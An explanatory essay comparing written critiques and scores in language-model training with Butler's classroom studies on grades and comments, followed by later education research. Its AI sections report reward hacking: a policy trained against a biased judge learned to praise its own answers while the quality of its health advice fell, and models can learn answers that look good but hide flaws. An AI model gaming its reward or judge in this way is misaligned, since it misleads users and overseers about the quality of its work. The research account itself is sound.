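# Critiques that carry a score: what pupils and language models learn from words, numbers and both

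## What is the difference between a critique, a score and a reward?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on feedback about its answers. That feedback often combines written criticism with a number that rates the answer. Teachers mark essays the same way, and a classroom experiment that Ruth Butler published in 1988 suggests this can backfire, because pupils who got only comments improved while those who also got a grade did worse. Whether something similar can happen with a language model depends on how developers use the words and the number.

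Suppose a user asks a model why bread goes stale. The model answers that the starch slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm, and adds that a refrigerator will keep the loaf fresh for longer. A second model reviews the answer and writes: "The account of the starch is right and easy to follow. The advice about the refrigerator is wrong, because cold makes bread go stale faster." It then gives the answer 7 out of 10.

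The two sentences are a critique, which means written feedback on a model's output, from a person or another model. (A teacher's written feedback on a pupil's work is usually called a comment.) The 7 is a score, a number that rates an output, however it is used afterwards. A reader can tell from the critique which sentence to keep and which to change, but can tell from the 7 only that the answer was decent. An answer with sound advice on storage and a muddled account of the starch could have earned the same mark.

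### How a score changes a model

A score becomes a reward when a training program uses it to update a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what the model writes. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function that gives every possible action a probability in each situation, and uses a thermostat as an example. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, it gets more reward for heating a cold room than a warm one, and it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

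The policy can give many answers to the bread question, some more likely than others. In training it produces several of them, each gets a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the answers with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a 7 depends on the other rewards. A 7 makes the refrigerator answer more likely if the other answers averaged 5, but less likely if they averaged 8. Trainers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it began.

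Usually one reward covers the entire answer. If the 7 beats the group's average, training makes both the sentence about starch and the sentence about the refrigerator more likely, even though the reviewer caught the mistake. Over many samples, training may correct this, since answers without the bad advice should score a little higher. But the policy has to learn this by trial and comparison, because its training signal contains no information about cold.

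Rewards for open-ended answers usually come from a reward model. The older kind takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which it has learned to predict from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a newer, generative kind that writes a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving its verdict. The same paper cites evidence that the verdict can be correct even when the reasons given for it are unreliable.

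A critic is a model that writes critiques, with or without a score. The reviewer of the bread answer is a critic because it wrote two sentences of critique, and it is also a reward model if a trainer uses its score of 7 as a reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses "critic" in an older sense from reinforcement learning, to mean a network that writes no words and estimates how much reward the policy can still expect at each point in an answer.

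### A score the model reads, and a score that trains it

Suppose someone pastes the critique and the 7 into the first model's prompt and asks for a better answer. The model now reads both as text, which puts it in something like the position of the pupil, who sees the words and the mark together. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a model scores its current answer, gives a reason and a suggestion, and rewrites the answer by the same criteria. This rewriting doesn't change the model's weights, so if someone asks about bread in a new conversation, the answer may well mention the refrigerator again.

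In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy reads neither the critique nor the score. The training program compares the score with other scores and changes the policy's weights. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, reason at length about the merits of short stories and then score each out of 100. To find out how far training could go, they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the score alone, and the expert's scores rose by 39 points. The expert's written reasoning affected the policy only through the score.

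The critiques may also go to a different model from the scores. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate and criticise about 256,000 answers. They trained a critic on the critiques and a reward model on scores and some older preference data. They then trained a chat model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model but not the critic.

In some cases, though, the content of a critique does reach the policy. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, writes in a post about its coding model Composer 2.5 that a final reward shows that something went wrong but is a noisy guide to where. It therefore added short written hints to the training. For the bread answer, the trainer would do roughly the following. It would put a hint, such as "cold speeds up staling", into the context just before the passage that went wrong, which would lower the probability the model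 gives to the word "refrigerator". It would then adjust the weights so that, at that passage, the model's probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it.

### RLAIF, over-optimization and reward hacking

If the judge is a model, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two forms. A language model can label which of two answers is better, and those labels train a reward model, or it can supply the reward directly. If the 7 for the bread answer went straight into an update, that would be the direct form. Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model judged answers against written principles, such as whether an answer is truthful. In the first half of that method, the model also criticised and rewrote its answers, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on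 the rewritten versions, so the critiques reached the policy as better examples. RLAIF has spread largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from an AI model less than a cent.

Over-optimization is the point in training after which the reward still rises while real quality stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls over-optimization a measurement problem, because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but that measure no longer tracks the goal. Ye and Benton saw this when they let Qwen3-8B grade its own stories in place of the expert. The expert's marks for the stories rose at first, then started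 to fall within a few hundred training steps. At its peak, the policy's gain was only 8% of what it achieved when they trained it on the expert's marks.

Reward hacking means raising the reward by means that do not improve the work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise

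Wang and colleagues define hacking as a rise in the bias term during training while true quality stays flat or drops. To observe it, they deliberately added a bias, a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a small model on medical questions. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, before any training, 47.4 after training with the plain judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The bias was artificial, but they also cite reports of self-praise in ordinary training runs. A policy that hacked its reward on the bread question might end its answer with "This is a complete and accurate explanation" without changing what it says about the refrigerator.

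### Critics, from helpers of human raters to sources of reward

Researchers first built critique models to help people notice flaws in model outputs. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that people overlook errors in hard tasks, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to write answers that look good but contain flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques of summaries. In one example, a model's summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in the video game Minecraft.

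Raters who saw eight such critiques per summary found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. When a writer had planted a flaw to mislead them, they found it 45% of the time, against 27% without help. The average score they gave model-written summaries also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. The critiques therefore changed the score through a human reader. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and saw no clear sign that larger models closed the gap. A model can apparently give a flawed answer a low score and still fail to write the critique that would justify it.

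Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code with a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT. Contractors hid bugs in model-written programs and rated critiques of those programs. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained against that reward model. CriticGPT was therefore also a policy, and it learned to write critiques from a numerical reward. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. OpenAI still aimed to help human raters. McAleese and colleagues assumed that raters who catch more bugs produce better policies, because testing this directly would have been too expensive.

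By then critics had begun to supply training signals, as in the UltraFeedback data. *Prometheus* (2023), an early model built for evaluation, learned from written feedback whose last sentence had to state the overall score. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for sarcasm detection to give feedback and a score in one response. It rewards the score for matching whether the answer was right and, separately, the feedback for leading to a better revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding a critique, including rating its text alone and checking whether the revised answer is better than the original.

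### Why ask one model for both?

Critiques carry scores mostly for convenience. GRPO and similar algorithms need numerical rewards, so a written critique has to be converted into a number before it can serve as one. A model that has already read the answer to criticise it can add the number in the same call with little extra computation. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) has its model put the reasoning and the score between separate tags so that a program can easily extract the score.

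Writing a critique first may also make the score more reliable, which is why Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give its reasons before its scores. Such a critique serves as working notes for the judge, and many training runs never show it to the policy.

### The question and its rival answers

A number given with a critique may lead a model to chase the score and neglect the content of the critique, as the classroom result would suggest. This is called crowding out, a loss of learning from words caused by the number given with them. If crowding out occurs, a model that receives the two sentences and the 7 should fix the refrigerator advice less often than a model that receives only the two sentences. A policy that praises its own answers to get a higher score from a judge does not prove crowding out, because this can happen even when there was never a critique to learn from.

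A second answer is that the number is harmless or even useful. The model could infer from a score of 7 that the answer needs one repair rather than a rewrite. In training, scores let an algorithm rank thousands of answers, too many for anyone to sort by reading critiques.

The critique may also never reach the policy. If the training program uses only the 7 and discards the words, the policy may go on recommending the refrigerator.

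## What happened when pupils were given grades, comments or both?

In the 1980s many teachers seemed to believe that a personal comment makes up for any harm a grade does. Butler (1988) tested this belief in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*. She predicted that pupils who got both a grade and a comment would behave much like pupils who got only a grade, and that they would remember and use the comment less than pupils who got only a comment.

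### How the experiment worked

Butler randomly picked 12 fifth- and sixth-grade classes from four city schools in Israel, then randomly assigned four to get comments on their work, four to get grades and four to get both. All the pupils took part, but Butler analysed only 132 of them, 44 in each condition, with an average age of just under 12. Half came from the top quarter of their class in language and mathematics and half from the bottom quarter, so there are no results for pupils in the middle.

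There were two kinds of task. One called for convergent thinking, in which an answer is either right or wrong. Pupils made as many words as they could from Hebrew letters arranged in five concentric circles, starting from a letter in the centre and working outwards. A word of two or three letters earned one point and a longer word earned two. The other task called for divergent thinking, in which many answers are possible and inventiveness counts. Pupils listed uses for an object, and two judges scored the number, variety, detail and originality of their ideas. An idea counted as original if it appeared in no more than a tenth of the papers, and originality had double weight.

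In the first session, pupils had ten minutes for each task and expected no feedback. Two days later they got their booklets back with a comment, a grade or both. The experimenters told them to expect the same kind of feedback again, and the pupils did a new pair of tasks. Three hours later they got feedback on that pair and did a third, but the experimenters now said that nobody would evaluate the work. The first and third sessions used the same types of task, and a pilot study had found the two sets equally hard. The second session used somewhat different puzzles, so the fairest comparison is between the first and third sessions.

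Grades ran from 40 to 99. Butler fitted them to a bell curve, and the experimenters told pupils that a grade showed how they had done relative to the rest of the class. Each comment was a single sentence in a standard form. For example, it told pupils that they had found quite a few correct words and could perhaps find more long words, more short words or simply more words. On the divergent task, the suggestion was to think of more ideas, more varied ideas or more unusual ones.

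The experimenters had already read these criteria aloud to everyone, so a comment added only a hint about which criterion the pupil might work on. The critique of the bread answer contains much more, because it corrects a factual error. If Butler's comments helped, they did so without teaching pupils anything new about the tasks.

### How the scores changed

Before any feedback, the three groups scored about the same. The table shows average scores in the first and third sessions, with the change in brackets.

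| Feedback | Word task, high achievers | Word task, low achievers | Divergent task, high achievers | Divergent task, low achievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18.77 → 24.27 (+29%) | 10.14 → 13.50 (+33%) | 19.36 → 24.95 (+29%) | 10.27 → 14.27 (+39%) |
| Grades | 19.64 → 16.45 (−16%) | 9.86 → 8.59 (−13%) | 19.68 → 14.91 (−24%) | 10.32 → 8.50 (−18%) |
| Both | 19.60 → 11.82 (−40%) | 9.64 → 5.82 (−40%) | 18.68 → 14.95 (−20%) | 10.12 → 9.18 (−9%) |

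Pupils who got only comments improved by about 30% on the word task and by at least that much on the divergent task. Pupils who got only grades did worse than they had at the start, and so did pupils who got both. On the word task, the scores of pupils who got both fell by 40%, far more than the scores of those who got only grades.

Butler did not predict this last result, because she expected the two graded groups to do equally badly. Their scores did not differ significantly on the divergent task, but they did on the word task, where the gap had already appeared in the second session. In that session, high achievers averaged 24.95 with grades, 25.36 with comments and only 16.77 with both. Butler does not explain in her discussion why adding a friendly comment should make a grade more harmful.

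Part of the gap may come from differences between classes. Butler assigned whole classes to the conditions but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned each one separately. Classmates share a teacher, a room and a session with the experimenter, so their scores tend to be similar. With about 11 analysed pupils per class, even a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores would mean that the 132 pupils provide about as much information as 66 unrelated ones, and that the paper's tests overstate the significance of the differences. Each condition had only four classes, so one class that did unusually badly could account for some of the difference between a grade and a grade with a comment. It is less likely to explain the advantage of comments alone, which was larger and appeared on both tasks.

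Butler also writes that low achievers who got comments beat high achievers in the other two groups on the divergent task. They did in the second session, scoring 17.64 against 16.09 and 14.36, but in the third session they were slightly behind, according to her own table.

### Did pupils act on the comment?

Total scores can't show whether pupils used what the comment said. To find out, Butler grouped the pupils by the suggestion they had read after the first session, then counted how many had improved on each part of the task by the third session. The next table shows how many improved on the part their own comment had named.

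| Suggestion in the comment | Improved on it, comment alone | Improved on it, comment and grade |
|---|---|---|
| More short words | 87% | 31% |
| More long words | 92% | 35% |
| More ideas | 100% | 22% |
| More varied ideas | 92% | 31% |
| More unusual ideas | 77% | 20% |

With comments alone, pupils improved mainly where the comment pointed. Of those who read that they could find more short words, 87% did so and only 27% found more long words. Of those whose comment mentioned long words, 92% found more long words and 42% found more short ones. (Butler's text gives the 27%, and the 92% for long words. Her table appears to have 21% and 95% in those places, which would make the pattern slightly stronger.)

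When pupils got a grade with the comment, it hardly mattered which suggestion they had read. Among those whose comment asked for long words, 35% produced more of them, compared with 25% of those whose comment asked for short words. On the divergent task, 31% produced more varied ideas after a comment about variety, and 30% did so after a comment about unusual ideas. The groups averaged about 15 pupils, so a ten-point gap means little. The gaps of 45 points or more among pupils who got only comments are much harder to attribute to chance.

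Butler considered two simple explanations for the pattern in the comments group, but neither seems sufficient. The pupils might have been following instructions, or they might have improved where the comment pointed because that was usually their weakest spot, where they had the most room to improve. If either explanation were enough, pupils who also got a grade should have shown the same pattern, because they read the same kind of sentence about the same kind of weakness.

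A harder problem is that most pupils who got both a grade and a comment did worse overall. A child who has lost interest in a puzzle won't improve on any part of it, even if they understood the suggestion. The grade may have distracted pupils from the comment, or they may have understood the comment but no longer cared to act on it. In either case the grade would have crowded out the comment, but the remedies would differ.

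### What pupils remembered

The recall test is relevant to the first possibility. At the end of the third session, Butler asked pupils to write down the feedback they had received on the second session's divergent task. They had read that feedback earlier in the third session, then worked on new puzzles for about twenty minutes.

Of the pupils who got only a comment, 84% remembered all of it and 95% remembered at least part. Of those who got both a grade and a comment, 28% remembered the whole comment and 45% remembered at least part, even though the question asked for the grade and the comment. The 45% consists of 11% who recalled only the comment, in whole or in part, and 34% who also recalled the grade. Of all the pupils who got both, 87% remembered the grade, nearly the same share as among pupils who got only a grade.

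Some of this may reflect ordinary memory, since pupils with both had two things to remember and a two-digit number is easier to remember than a sentence. But one extra number seems unlikely to explain all of a fall from 84% to 28% in complete recall. The test doesn't establish that forgetting caused the poor results, because it covered the comment on the second session's work, while the count of improvements used the comment on the first. Butler also doesn't report whether the pupils who forgot their comment were the ones who failed to improve.

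### Pupils who got no feedback at all

Every group in the 1988 experiment got some feedback, which makes the falls in the table hard to interpret. Children may do worse on a third round of puzzles simply because they are bored.

An earlier experiment included the missing no-feedback group. Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, randomly assigned nine sixth-grade classes to receive comments, grades or no feedback, with no class receiving both comments and grades. They analysed results from all 261 pupils. The procedure was much the same, with three sessions over two days, and pupils did not expect feedback after the last session, but they had only five minutes for each task. In the first and third sessions, the word task was to make words from the letters of a longer word.

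Between the first and third sessions, the average scores of pupils who received no feedback fell by 26% on the word task and 38% on the divergent task. Pupils who received comments improved by 43% on the word task and 31% on the divergent task. Pupils who received grades improved by 32% on the word task, which was not significantly different from the result for comments, but their scores on the divergent task fell by 32%, about as much as with no feedback.

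Pupils given only grades improved on the word puzzle in the 1986 experiment but got worse on it in the 1988 one. The puzzles, the time allowed and the mix of pupils all differed, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered. The result for the divergent task is firmer, because in both experiments pupils improved after comments and got worse after grades.

The comments in 1986 were blunter, too. One typical comment told a pupil, without a "maybe", that he or she had written many short words but not many long ones. Pupils who received comments still improved, even in the detail of their ideas, which neither the instructions nor the comments mentioned. Their score for detail rose from 2.08 to 3.53, while it fell among the other pupils. Butler and Nisan took this as a sign that comments did more than remind pupils of the marking criteria. They thought the comments kept pupils interested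 in the tasks themselves.

Answers to the questionnaire at the end fit that reading. When asked what had mattered most to their effort, 70% of pupils who got comments chose interest, against 34% of those who got grades. Among graded pupils, 27% chose wanting to avoid a poor result, against 9% of those with comments. Most graded pupils (79%) said they would rather have had written comments, and almost half of the pupils who had received no feedback wanted a grade.

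Butler and Nisan warned against applying their results directly to schools, because their puzzles were fun to begin with, every pupil could succeed to some extent, and three short sessions are much less than a school year. The same caution applies to the 1988 experiment, whose puzzles were just as short and weren't part of the curriculum. Teachers usually hope a comment will lead a pupil to revise a piece of work, but in both studies pupils started a new puzzle each time instead of revising.

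### More answers, but not better ones

In 1986, graded pupils kept up with the comments group on the word task mainly by producing more short words. Their average number of short words rose from 10.4 to 17.8, slightly more than in the comments group. Their average number of long words rose only from 5.5 to 5.9, while pupils with comments went from 5.1 to 6.8. On the divergent task, graded pupils produced only 7% fewer ideas than before, but the variety of those ideas fell by 48% and their originality by 59%.

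Butler saw the same thing in the second session of the 1988 experiment, when pupils expected another grade. Graded pupils wrote more short words and fewer long ones than pupils given comments, which is how some of them reached similar totals. She concluded that the prospect of a grade encourages even high achievers to earn marks in the easiest way, by producing more work rather than better work.

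In the 1986 study, pupils who got no feedback lost slightly more originality than graded pupils did, so it would be going too far to say that grades destroyed it. The two groups differed significantly on only one part of the divergent score, the number of ideas. Grades seem to have kept pupils producing ideas but done nothing to maintain the quality of those ideas.

### Why would a grade do this?

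Butler's explanation uses a distinction taken largely from the psychologist John Nicholls. A task-involved pupil wants to get better at the task and judges progress against its demands or their own earlier attempts. An ego-involved pupil wants to look able, or to avoid looking unable, and judges the result by how others did. According to Nicholls, by about fourth grade most children see ability as a fixed trait revealed by comparison with others. A grade that ranks them against classmates would then shift their attention from the puzzle to their standing, even if a comment came with it.

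If this account is right, strong pupils should stay interested as long as more grades are coming, because they expect to do well, while weak pupils should get discouraged. Once the grades stop, strong pupils should lose interest too, because the puzzle no longer lets them show what they can do.

In the 1988 experiment, pupils rated their interest in the tasks on a seven-point scale. All groups began at about 6 or above, and pupils who got only comments stayed there. Among pupils who got only grades, high achievers gave the tasks about 5.6 in the second session and low achievers about 3.5. In the third session, with no more grades to come, high and low achievers were both at about 4.4. Ratings from pupils who got grades and comments followed a similar path and ended at about 4.9. Butler also asked pupils how many more tasks they would like, on a scale up to seven. The answers fell from about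 six to between three and four among pupils who got only grades, and from six to four among those who got grades and comments.

Retellings of the study often miss the late drop among strong pupils. In their review of research on classroom assessment, Black and Wiliam write that high achievers stayed highly interested whatever feedback they got, and they give the number of pupils as 48 instead of 132. Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, also limits the harm to low achievers, which describes the second session well enough but not the third.

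Interest does not fully explain the scores. In the third session, pupils given both grades and comments were, if anything, slightly more interested than pupils given grades alone, but they scored much lower on the word task. Butler also acknowledges that strong pupils mostly got high grades and weak pupils low ones, so their different reactions could come from how able they thought they were or from the grade they had just seen. She kept grades in line with ability because giving a weak pupil a surprisingly high grade would have had effects of its own.

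The rival account is cognitive evaluation theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. Behaviourists had shown long before, as Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) recount, that people repeat an action for as long as they keep being rewarded for it. Cognitive evaluation theory concerns how rewards affect people's interest in the activity itself. It holds that a reward has a controlling side, which makes people feel they are acting for the reward, and an informational side, which lets them know how competent they are. Interest falls if the controlling side is more prominent, but holds or grows if the reward mainly shows people that they are competent. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) describes the contrast as one between events that promote choice and events that press a person toward a particular outcome.

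On this view grades do harm because pupils feel them as pressure, and that is how Butler and Nisan had explained their results in 1986. By 1988 Butler thought the theory fitted poorly. If grades work as pressure, she argued, they should have lowered everyone's interest in the second session already, but high achievers largely kept theirs. Low grades are also bad news about competence, so low achievers should have been worse off than high achievers in the third session too, and they weren't. And her comments, with their suggestions for improvement, seemed at least as controlling as a phrase like "keep up the good work", which Ryan had found to reduce interest. (Black and Wiliam nonetheless say that she discussed her results in terms of cognitive evaluation theory, without mentioning that she argued against it.)

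A year earlier, she had tested the two theories more directly. In *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987), Butler gave 200 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils divergent-thinking tasks over three sessions. After the first two, pupils received comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback. Interest and performance in the last session were highest among pupils who had received comments, for both high and low achievers. Praise had much the same effect as grades, and pupils who received either were the most likely to explain their effort and results in ego-involved terms. Butler argued that cognitive evaluation theory would not have predicted this, because praise is positive information about competence.

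Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, objected that Butler had misrepresented their theory, overlooked several relevant studies and drawn conclusions that her data did not necessarily support. Butler (1989), in *On the Psychological Meaning of Information About Competence*, replied that they put too much weight on autonomy and too little on what people are trying to achieve, and proposed combining the two theories. They disagreed about why grades do harm, but Ryan and Deci called her data "very interesting".

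The result for praise matters more for crowding out than the disagreement between the theories. Praise is all words, so if it affects pupils much as a grade does, the harm cannot come only from the number. Butler argues that feedback does harm when pupils take it as a judgment of themselves. The grades in the 1986 and 1988 experiments encouraged this because they ranked each child against the rest of the class. A mark that measured the work against a fixed standard might have crowded out the comment less, but neither experiment included one.

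## Has the classroom finding held up?

People who cite Butler's experiment often merge the claim that comments help pupils more than grades do with the claim that a grade spoils a comment given with it. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Suppose comments alone raise pupils' marks by ten points and grades alone raise them by two. The grade would have done damage only if pupils who got both gained less than ten points. Testing the second claim requires comparing pupils who get both with pupils who get only comments, and few researchers have done so.

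### Comments compared with grades

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on the first claim. Its four meta-analyses combine the results of many studies of elementary and secondary school pupils. They compare grades with no feedback, and grades with comments, for both achievement and motivation. Pupils who got grades achieved more than pupils who got no feedback, but were less motivated. Pupils who got comments achieved more and were more motivated than pupils who got grades.

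The first claim has held up, though grades also seem to do some good. Butler and Nisan had seen a hint of this in 1986, when graded pupils improved on the word puzzle and pupils without feedback got worse. The effects varied a good deal with the kind of motivation, the school subject and how well the pupils were already doing, and some of the effects on motivation were small. Koenka and colleagues could not test whether grades that rank pupils have different effects from grades that measure them against a fixed standard.

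Comments may beat grades simply because they contain more information. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of feedback in education and sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback contained. Rewards and punishments, which contain very little, improved results by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Corrective feedback, which typically gives the right answer, improved them by 0.46, and feedback that also helped learners manage their own work improved them by 0.99. These averages come from different studies with different pupils and tasks, so comparisons between them are rough. But if comments help because of the information they contain, adding a grade should do no harm, because the comment still contains the same information.

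### Adding a comment to a grade

The oldest well-known experiment on combining scores with comments seems to contradict Butler. In 1958, the psychologist Ellis Page had 74 secondary school teachers mark a test as usual and then divide the papers at random into three groups. The first group of pupils got only a score and a letter grade. The second also got a standard comment for their grade, such as "Good work. Keep at it" for a B or "Let's raise this grade!" for an F. The third got a score, a grade and whatever comment the teacher chose to write. On the next test, pupils who had received standard comments did better than those who had received none, and those who had received individual comments did better still.

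Page's results show that a comment can help even next to a grade. Every pupil got a grade, so the results don't show whether the same comments would have helped more without one. The standard comments contained no advice on how to improve, so their benefit must have come from encouragement. The comment for an F told pupils to work on the grade itself.

It is also unclear how far to trust the result. In *Are comments on student work superior to grades* (Phi Delta Kappan, 2019), Guskey writes that later studies confirmed it and cites a 1976 paper by Stewart and White as an example. But according to Krampen's *Differential Effects of Teacher Comments* (1987), Stewart and White surveyed 12 attempts to replicate Page's findings, found little agreement with his main result, and concluded that there was no consistent evidence of an effect in elementary or secondary schools.

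### Adding a grade to a comment

Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, tested the second claim directly with 464 students from introductory psychology courses at two American universities. The students wrote a 500-word essay that counted towards the course, then read their feedback a week later and revised the essay. Unlike Butler's pupils, they could apply the comments to the same piece of work.

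About a third of the students got no comments. Another third got detailed comments that seemed to come from the instructor, with the student's first name and a picture of a professor on the screen. The rest got equivalent comments that seemed to come from a computer. In fact, both sets combined the output of an essay-scoring program with the researchers' standard comments on content. Half of each group saw their draft's mark out of 100. The drafts averaged about 74. The table gives the average mark for the revised essays, adjusted for differences between the drafts.

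| Apparent source of comments | Draft grade hidden | Draft grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 74.65 | 75.37 |
| Computer | 80.93 | 80.43 |
| Instructor | 82.74 | 79.63 |

Comments from the "instructor" raised scores by about eight points when the grade was hidden. Showing the grade reduced that gain by about three points. In Butler's experiment, by contrast, pupils who got both a grade and comments ended up doing worse than when they started. With comments from the "computer", seeing the grade made almost no difference on average, and with no comments, students who saw their grade did slightly better.

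The average for the computer hides opposite results for weaker and stronger students. Among students whose drafts scored 69 or below, a grade from the "instructor" lowered the final mark from 77.24 to 72.07, but a grade from the "computer" raised it from 72.07 to 75.50. These groups had only about 20 students each. Students with better drafts did worse with a grade whether it seemed to come from a person or a machine. (Lipnevich and Smith call this result significant for the highest scorers, but the test statistic they report, 3.72, falls just short of the usual threshold of about 3.92.)

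Half the students also got a line of praise, such as "You made a very good start with this essay". Across all sources of feedback, students who saw a grade ended with 79.26 if they also got praise and 77.69 if they did not. Among students who saw no grade, those who got praise did slightly worse. The best results in the experiment came from students who got the instructor's comments with neither a grade nor praise.

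Lipnevich and Smith explain the harm with a theory by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, who hold that feedback works less well when it draws attention from the task to the self. Students who saw their grade did report more negative feelings and less confidence. But these reports did not differ significantly with the source of the feedback, so they alone do not explain why the instructor's grade did more harm than the computer's. Perhaps students cared more about what the instructor thought of them, although the experiment did not measure this.

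### Showing and hiding grades over two months

Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, followed 99 pupils, aged 15 on average, in four classes at a Madrid school. The pupils did four history tasks over about two months and always got written comments. Two classes saw their grades only on the first two tasks, and the other two classes saw theirs only on the last two. Everyone knew that the teachers were grading every task. The marks below are out of 10.

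| Order | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades shown, then hidden | 5.89 (shown) | 5.81 (shown) | 6.80 (hidden) | 6.73 (hidden) |
| Grades hidden, then shown | 6.37 (hidden) | 5.83 (hidden) | 5.40 (shown) | 6.86 (shown) |

The clearest difference was on the third task, when the classes swapped conditions. Pupils whose grades were now hidden did much better than pupils who would now see them. By the fourth task the difference had disappeared. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias conclude that showing grades does harm at first but that pupils get used to it.

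However, the order of events suggests that comments had little to do with this harm. Teachers told pupils before each task whether they would see a grade for it, but pupils got their feedback only after finishing. Before the third task, the pupils who did badly on it had received two rounds of comments without grades, while those who did well had received two rounds of comments with grades. If grades made comments less useful, the second group should have done worse. The first group then received a grade with their comments on the third task, and their average rose by almost one and a half points on the fourth.

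A more natural reading is that pupils did worse on the third task because they expected to see a grade. Even this is uncertain, since each order had only two classes. The two groups also scored almost the same on the second task, although only one of them was seeing grades. The comments were mostly short corrections of mistakes, which may not have helped much with the next history task, so pupils may have had little useful advice to ignore.

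### An experiment with all four kinds of feedback

Before publishing the meta-analyses, Alison Koenka ran an experiment with all the groups needed to separate the two claims. In *Grade Expectations* (2015), she randomly assigned 13 mathematics and science classes at a girls' secondary school to receive numerical grades, comments, both or no feedback on a test. The 161 pupils, in seventh to ninth grade, believed the test would count towards their final grade. They answered questions about their motivation at the start, after learning what kind of feedback they would get, and after getting it.

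Between the second and third surveys, only the pupils who got both a grade and comments became less confident that they could do well in the subject. But their interest in the subject for its own sake increased, as did their wish to learn the material thoroughly (their mastery goals). Interest increased similarly among pupils who got only comments. This is hard to reconcile with Butler's results, in which pupils who got both lost interest and pupils who got only comments kept it.

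In Ohio State's *Study wins prestigious award for EHE postdoctoral researcher*, Koenka says the pupils may have lost confidence because they felt overwhelmed by more feedback than they were used to, or because the feedback corrected an inflated view of their ability. If the second explanation is right, the loss may not have been a bad thing. She also suggests that teachers give comments before grades, so that pupils can concentrate on the comments.

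The experiment measured pupils' motivation, not their learning, so it cannot show whether the grade made the comments less useful. A pupil may say that she wants to master algebra and still not read the note about her mistake in question four. The experiment was also small, with about three classes for each kind of feedback, all from one competitive private school. It is still evidence against the idea that a grade always destroys the interest that a comment might have sustained.

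### Is it the number or the ranking?

Guskey also objects that people who cite Butler's experiment in support of "no grades, comments only" rarely mention that her grades ranked pupils against their classmates. He suspects that most of them have read only summaries of the study. He thinks grades tied to clear learning goals might have had quite different effects, and so might comments that attacked the pupil, such as one calling the paper among the worst in the class.

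Krampen had already tested something close to the second suggestion in 13 German mathematics classes with 385 pupils. All the pupils got grades on their exams. For half a school year, most classes also got one of three kinds of comment, which compared the pupil with classmates, dealt with the mathematics, or compared the pupil with their own earlier work. A control group got only grades. German grades run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

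After half a year, the average grade improved from 3.4 to 3.0 among pupils who got comments on their own progress and from 3.5 to 3.2 among those who got comments on the mathematics. It worsened from 3.3 to 3.4 in the control group and from 3.4 to 3.6 among pupils whose comments compared them with others. Weak pupils did worst with these comparisons, and their hopes of improving fell, while better pupils were unaffected or gained a little. Half a year after the comments stopped, the differences in grades had disappeared.

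All these pupils got grades, so the grades alone cannot account for the differences between them. Comments about the work helped even when they came with a grade, while comments that ranked pupils did harm. One weakness is that the teachers who wrote the comments also gave the grades, and a teacher who spends months praising a pupil's progress may start to see more of it. Still, the result fits earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) pooled 78 studies and found that negative feedback did less harm to people's interest in a task when it compared them with a fixed standard rather than with others, and when it told them how to improve.

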